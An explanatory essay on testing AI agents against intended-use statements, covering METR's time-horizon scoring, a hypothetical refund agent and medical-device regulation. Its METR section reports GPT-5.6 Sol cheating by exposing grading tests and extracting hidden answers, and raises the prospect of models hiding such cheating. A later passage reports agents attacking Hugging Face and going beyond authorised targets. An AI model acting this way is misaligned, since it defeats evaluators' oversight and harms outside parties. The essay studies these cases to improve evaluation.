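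The steering prompts are another weakness. One told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one had more than twice its expected value. Obeying that prompt shows a model's ability to follow instructions at least as much as any lasting tendency. The values measured without instructions are closer to what a shop would want to know. GPT-4.1 also both rated the intervals and identified which option each model had chosen, so a consistent error in its ratings would distort the results for every model.

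However, exam questions give propensities little chance to affect the result. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social situations, which are closer to the refund agent's work than a law school exam is. Nobody has yet tested the method in those settings.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's propensities can interfere with measuring its abilities, as happened in a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

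To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. This is the ability curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the demand level. The horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent often finishes them much sooner. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance on each task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

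When METR (2026) ran its tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a disallowed strategy, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

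METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the trend in METR's original plot as a doubling every four months. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. The rule also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule, but far ahead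 of both if cheating counts as success.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two of them are also well above 16 hours, beyond which METR's tasks give unreliable results. METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

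### Why no scoring rule is neutral

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly once and cheats six times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating.

The standard rule treats cheating as a sign of inability, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the runs better fits the definition of capability, which covers only genuine attempts. But if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the discarded runs are the ones it would have failed, and 75% is too high. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

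If the agent had been unable to cheat, anywhere from none to all of those six runs would have succeeded. Its honest success rate is therefore between 30% and 90%, assuming the other four runs stayed the same. The two extreme rules give the lowest and highest rates possible without assuming anything about why the agent cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that range is too wide to be much use.

Carro and colleagues distinguish an evaluation's *criterion*, the quality that makes an answer good, from its *metric*, the formula that turns answers into a number. METR used the same metric in all three calculations and changed only the criterion, from finishing the task within the rules to finishing it by any means. Choosing the criterion is a judgement about behaviour, and the ability score depends on that choice.

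The right criterion depends on the requirement. If the refund agent breaks into its test environment to read the correct decisions, the run shouldn't count towards its floor for applying the policy. The run also violates a prohibition on unauthorised access, and it is strong evidence that the agent has some of the hacking ability that the shop's ceiling forbids. If the shop recorded only "failed", it would miss both the violation and the evidence of hacking ability.

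Even the standard rule works only if the evaluators notice the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then has several people review them. A model that cheated just as often but hid it better would get a longer time horizon without being more capable. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and says it could become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

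METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. Some runs may therefore reflect unclear rules as well as the model's own tendencies. METR had already reported in June 2025 that recent models were trying to cheat on its tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks extend the range of the measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats.

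### Writing requirements that can be tested separately

The shop has an advantage over METR because its tasks are narrow and it can change them one feature at a time. To find out why the agent ignored the courier's receipt, it can send the same evidence as typed text. If the agent accepts 98% of typed receipts and 70% of photographed ones, it probably has trouble reading photographs. If it rejects both equally often, it is probably too resistant to evidence. A gap between typed and photographed receipts could also arise because the agent reads photographs accurately but gives them less weight, since people can fake them. The shop can check by asking the agent to transcribe the photographs. If the transcriptions are right, the agent can read the receipts but does not rely on them.

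Because firmness can be too weak or too strong, the shop shouldn't simply require the agent to be "firm with customers". It needs two behaviour requirements, each with its own test:

- The agent reverses a wrong refusal in at least 95% of cases where the customer supplies valid evidence.
- The agent keeps to a correct refusal in at least 99% of cases where the customer only complains.

An agent that never changes its mind passes the second test and fails the first. Both tests should use simple claims and evidence that is easy to understand, so that failures reflect how firm the agent is rather than how skilled it is.

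For capability floors, the shop should decide before testing how it will score a run that gets the right answer in the wrong way. In its test of 600 level-3 claims, the agent decided 582 correctly, which put the lower bound on its true success rate at 95.6%, above the floor of 95%. Suppose the engineers then discover that they left staff notes in the copied records, and that in six of the correct runs the agent took the original decision from a note. If the shop counts those runs as failures, the agent has 576 correct decisions and the lower bound falls to about 94.4%, so the shop can't claim that the agent meets the floor. If the shop discards them, the bound is 95.5% and the agent passes. The best solution is to delete the notes and repeat the test, so that nobody has to choose between these rules.

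A test of ability should remove every opportunity to cheat, but a test of conduct must leave some, because the shop also needs to know what the agent does when it can cheat. Easy questions won't show this if the agent misbehaves only when it gets stuck, so evaluators can set tasks that it can't complete honestly. Any apparent success then has to come from breaking the rules.

OpenAI built a test along these lines after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the announcement doesn't give the number of cases. A model that passes one such test may still fail another, since UK AISI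 later saw Astra attack simulated projects outside its assignment.

The refund shop can test its agent with impossible requests of its own. For example, a customer might have a convincing story and a photograph of broken headphones, but no order in the database. Since there is no qualifying order to find, the shop can count how often the agent refers the case to staff and how often it pays against somebody else's order.

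## Whether an intended use can be stated precisely enough to verify

Every test of the refund agent relies on the shop's written statement of the agent's intended use to determine which requests belong in the test and which answers count as correct. The statement excludes, for example, claims that a product injured somebody. Suppose a customer returns a kettle, mentions that it gave her son a small shock, and asks whether he should see a doctor. One tester might class this as a faulty kettle, which the agent should refund, and another as an injury claim, which the agent should refer to staff.

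A conventional refund program couldn't answer the question about the doctor, but a general-purpose language model can and often will. Customers may also ask the agent to explain consumer law or write a complaint to the courier. It can probably do both, although the shop never claimed or tested either ability.

Let m be the share of live requests that fall outside the statement, v the agent's failure rate on requests inside it, and g the share of outside requests that the agent correctly refers to staff. If every other answer to an outside request is wrong, the overall failure rate is

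$$v_{\text{all}} = (1-m)\,v + m\,(1-g)$$

If the agent fails on 5% of requests within its intended use, and 3% of all requests fall outside that use, it fails on 5.15% of all requests when it refers 90% of the outside ones and on 7.85% when it refers none. The shop therefore has to test the agent on outside requests too, and its staff have to agree on which requests those are.

### When a statement of use has legal force

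Medical devices are the best place to study this problem, because the maker's statement of use largely determines whether regulators have authority over a product and what evidence they can demand. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes "intended purpose" as the manufacturer's official claims about what a device does, who uses it, in what clinical setting, and how its output should influence decisions. These include claims in labels, instructions and advertising. A product with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring a disease, is a medical device. The purpose also helps determine the device's risk class, from I to III, and higher classes require more evidence.

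US law works in a similar way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device. Congress excluded software for running a clinic, keeping patient records, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, along with some tools that advise professionals. Most AI devices have reached the market after their manufacturers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, a comparison that includes intended use.

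A company could therefore put the same language model into two apps, one that encourages people to walk and one that manages heart disease, and only the second would be a medical device. This arrangement makes sense as long as the walking app doesn't manage heart disease when a user asks it to.

### Two products at the boundary

On 5 February 2026, MHRA held a workshop on this problem as part of the AI Airlock, its programme for working through regulatory difficulties with medical AI. The participants came from MHRA, the National Health Service (NHS), NICE (which advises the NHS on treatments), companies, universities and patient groups. The workshop, which MHRA calls a simulation, was a round-table discussion and did not test software, so the conclusions in its report are informed opinions. The report does not represent MHRA policy.

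The delegates discussed two real products. TORTUS listens to medical consultations and turns them into notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class, but it is hard to say when selecting and organising what a patient said becomes help with diagnosis. Nu is a health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool and not a medical device. Numan plans to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might count as a medical device once it interpreted a person's own medical data, or claimed to, in order to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

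The wording of a statement helped delegates somewhat, because verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "assess" tend to imply a medical purpose. But context also matters. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

They also thought the wording of a model's answer mattered. They counted "You have this disease" as medical advice but not "You may have this disease", because the second leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is unreliable, since the same model can produce either sentence in reply to the same question, and a frightened user may act on both in the same way. It also fits poorly with the MHRA's explanation that, for products used by the public, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis.

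Delegates concluded that a maker's stated intent and a disclaimer aren't enough when a product can do more than it was tested for, and that its actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a medical device. They wanted makers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to listed uses, disabling diagnostic output in non-clinical tools, and telling users to see a professional when they describe something serious. They also wanted makers to watch performance data and customer reviews for signs of unintended use. Delegates suggested that clinicians and the health system act as "smoke detectors", because members of the public may not notice when a product is operating outside its tested scope.

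Clinicians may not reliably catch errors either. Delegates worried that doctors who find TORTUS accurate will stop checking its notes. The product would then be used without a safeguard that its intended use assumes, even though neither the software nor the intended-use statement had changed.

### Starting from what the model can do

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that in EU law the problem is not only one of wording. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires what they call "forward-walking" risk management. The maker first defines the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, then estimates and reduces the risks of that use, then monitors the device after release. The later steps all depend on that definition.

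Onitiu and colleagues imagine a tool based on a language model. A general practitioner uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray and asks for possible diagnoses. The maker states that the tool is intended to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, but not emergency care or decisions about follow-up scans. Onitiu and colleagues find three ways in which this apparently precise statement fails.

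Users can change a tool's use through their questions. One doctor asks for a report on suspected lung cancer. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and when it answers, it is helping to diagnose other lung diseases.

The maker's attempts to reduce risk can also leave it unsure what risk remains. Suppose the tool invents symptoms that suggest pneumonia. The maker can't easily estimate how often this will happen across every question a doctor might ask, so it has to rank the fault by severity alone. If it assumes the worst, the tool looks too dangerous to sell, but if it assumes something milder, it may underestimate the danger. Training with human feedback can penalise obviously false statements, but an invented symptom is harder to catch because it is a real symptom of pneumonia that this patient doesn't have.

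Finally, new uses can appear after release, as doctors try the tool on other patients and conditions. A new claim or use may require a new assessment, but the maker has no firm baseline for deciding whether a claim or use is new.

Their remedy is to "walk backward". The maker first explores what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering medical questions, and asks which uses could follow. It then works out which questions the tool can handle, how users need to phrase them, and which clinical need the answers would meet. For each task, it records which risks its controls reduce and why the remaining risks are acceptable. It also sets boundaries for monitoring the tool at scale. The method supplements the existing sequence, since it still produces a statement of intended use and the maker must manage risk as the regulation requires.

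The refund shop could do the same with its kettle problem. Before finalising the statement, it would run the model without restrictions on a few hundred real messages and record everything the model offered to do. If the model readily gave medical advice, the shop would have to test that advice or block it. If the shop started from the written statement, as is usual, it might not discover this behaviour until a customer asked for medical advice.

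Onitiu and colleagues make a good case that an open text box weakens a statement of use, but some of their argument goes too far. A doctor who asks about an abscess hasn't changed what the maker intended, and the regulation already has categories for foreseeable misuse and "off-label" use. They also describe models as learning new uses after release, but a model with frozen weights does not retrain itself, so its new uses come mainly from users, updates and changes in the surrounding software. Exploration also can't reveal everything a model can do, for the same reasons that it is hard to show by testing that an ability is absent. Their case rests on an imaginary device, and they report no trial of the method. They acknowledge that the method also requires information from the companies that build the underlying models, which device makers often lack.

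### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses both intended purpose and capability. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Many systems, such as those for screening job applicants, count as high-risk because of their intended purpose.

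A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess, so the Act sorts these models by capability. Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is no evidence that the model is fit for any particular job.

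The Act connects the two approaches through the company that chooses the use. If a company changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk, it takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. Somebody therefore still has to write down a purpose, and the difficulties that Onitiu and colleagues describe apply to that written purpose too.

### Regulators' current proposals

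The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, ties validation to intended use. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026) defines validation as objective evidence that "requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". Under this definition, a maker cannot validate a system without specifying its use.

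The draft treats a general-purpose model as a component that someone else supplies. It says makers should first ask whether they need an AI model at all, since fixed rules might do the job. If they do use a general-purpose model, they should find out its version history, its known limitations and how often the supplier updates it. They should also add guardrails and human oversight, and watch for unexpected behaviour after release. The draft warns that generative devices can drift quickly and unpredictably, and that their normal variation makes drift harder to recognise. It also says it does not cover such devices comprehensively. IMDRF (2026) approved the draft for a 90-day public consultation, so its contents may change.

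In August 2026, the US FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

The FDA acknowledges that the limits of such a device's use may be uncertain. It is considering an evaluation modelled on how hospitals assess and credential doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Benchmarks would first measure clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. The maker would then have to show that the device works in clinical conditions, perhaps by running it on past patient data or alongside doctors without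 affecting care. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that tests might check whether a device recognises emergencies and stays within its stated purpose. The proposal thus combines minimum capability requirements with behaviour requirements.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness. A medical exam can test only a small part of medicine because examiners know a lot about which knowledge and mistakes tend to occur together in people. A model that passes the same exam may fail on questions any doctor would find easy. The clinical stage would catch some of these failures, but only for the patients and questions it includes.

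The FDA is also considering a file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could submit information about the model once, for use in reviews of many devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any device use. Each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

### Narrowing the product

When a product's scope is uncertain, its developer can restrict the product until testers can cover it. The refund shop could replace its open text box with a form with fields for an order number, a reason from a list and a photograph. Customers could no longer ask about doctors or consumer law, and every request would fall into a category the shop had tested.

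Regulating by intended use has the longer record. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. These authorisations are good evidence that makers can state an AI product's use precisely enough for a regulator to review it, but weaker evidence that the devices stay within that use or that patients do better as a result. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device with generative AI.

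Two narrow products may change that. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 the FDA gave "Breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both products draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Breakthrough status speeds up development and review but does not allow the products to be sold.

Restrictions can also block requests the maker wants the system to handle. If a filter for injuries refers every message containing the word "shock" to staff, it will catch the message about the kettle, but also messages from customers who were shocked by a delivery charge. If it wrongly refers 2% of the shop's 48,500 in-scope requests a year, staff will receive 970 extra cases a year.

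Airlock delegates pointed out that patients who find a regulated medical tool too restrictive can turn to a general-purpose chatbot with fewer limits. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but a device maker can't enforce that. So the safety of a narrow product depends partly on what its users do after it declines to answer.

### Accepting a broad use and monitoring it

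The alternative is to allow a wider use before all the evidence has been gathered, and rely on monitoring to find problems the tests missed. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Supporters can argue that testers will never anticipate every question, and that holding back a useful tool for years also harms patients.

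A device can have a broad intended use and still face tighter limits on some functions than on others. The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, supports this approach in principle. A regulator could then accept a vague boundary around general health information but require a precise one around prescribing.

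If a device is intended to give information but not instructions, compliance is difficult to verify in conversation, because an exchange that begins with information can end with instructions. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of crossing into instructions, the chance of at least one crossing in 20 replies is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Testing single replies would make the device look far safer than it is in long conversations.

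Monitoring takes longer to find rare problems than common ones. If one conversation in 200 falls outside the tested use, reviewers who read 200 random conversations a week have a 63% chance of seeing an example in the first week. If one in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, they would need to read about 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing an example, by the 3/n rule, which would take nearly three years. An app with 10,000 conversations a day would have given dangerous advice about a thousand times by then. Software can read every conversation, and Numan has built a monitoring system called Aegis for Nu, but MHRA gives no figures for how much Aegis misses.

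There is little evidence that monitoring can replace testing before release. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since required it to report whether it needs new powers to oversee these devices after release. For planned changes, a maker can already submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future modifications and how the maker will assess them, and then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan suits a scheduled model update better than an unforeseen use.

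### Testing the statement itself

A shop or a device maker can check how precise its statement is before it tests the product. The refund shop could collect 200 borderline requests, such as the one about the kettle, and ask two staff members who did not write the statement to mark whether each request falls inside it. If they agree on only 120, the other 80 have no settled correct answer, and the agent's score on them means little. The shop could then rewrite the exclusion as "any message that mentions physical harm to a person or animal, however slight" and repeat the check with new requests. If the two agreed on 190 of 200, the statement would be precise enough for most purposes. The remaining disagreements would show which cases the shop should send to staff by default.

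Numan would find this harder with Nu. Airlock delegates noted that the current rules don't settle whether telling a user that she is anaemic, or that she has low iron, counts as direct diagnosis. Numan's statement depends on that term, which regulators have not yet made precise, so two careful readers could disagree about whether such a reply fits the statement, however well it is written.
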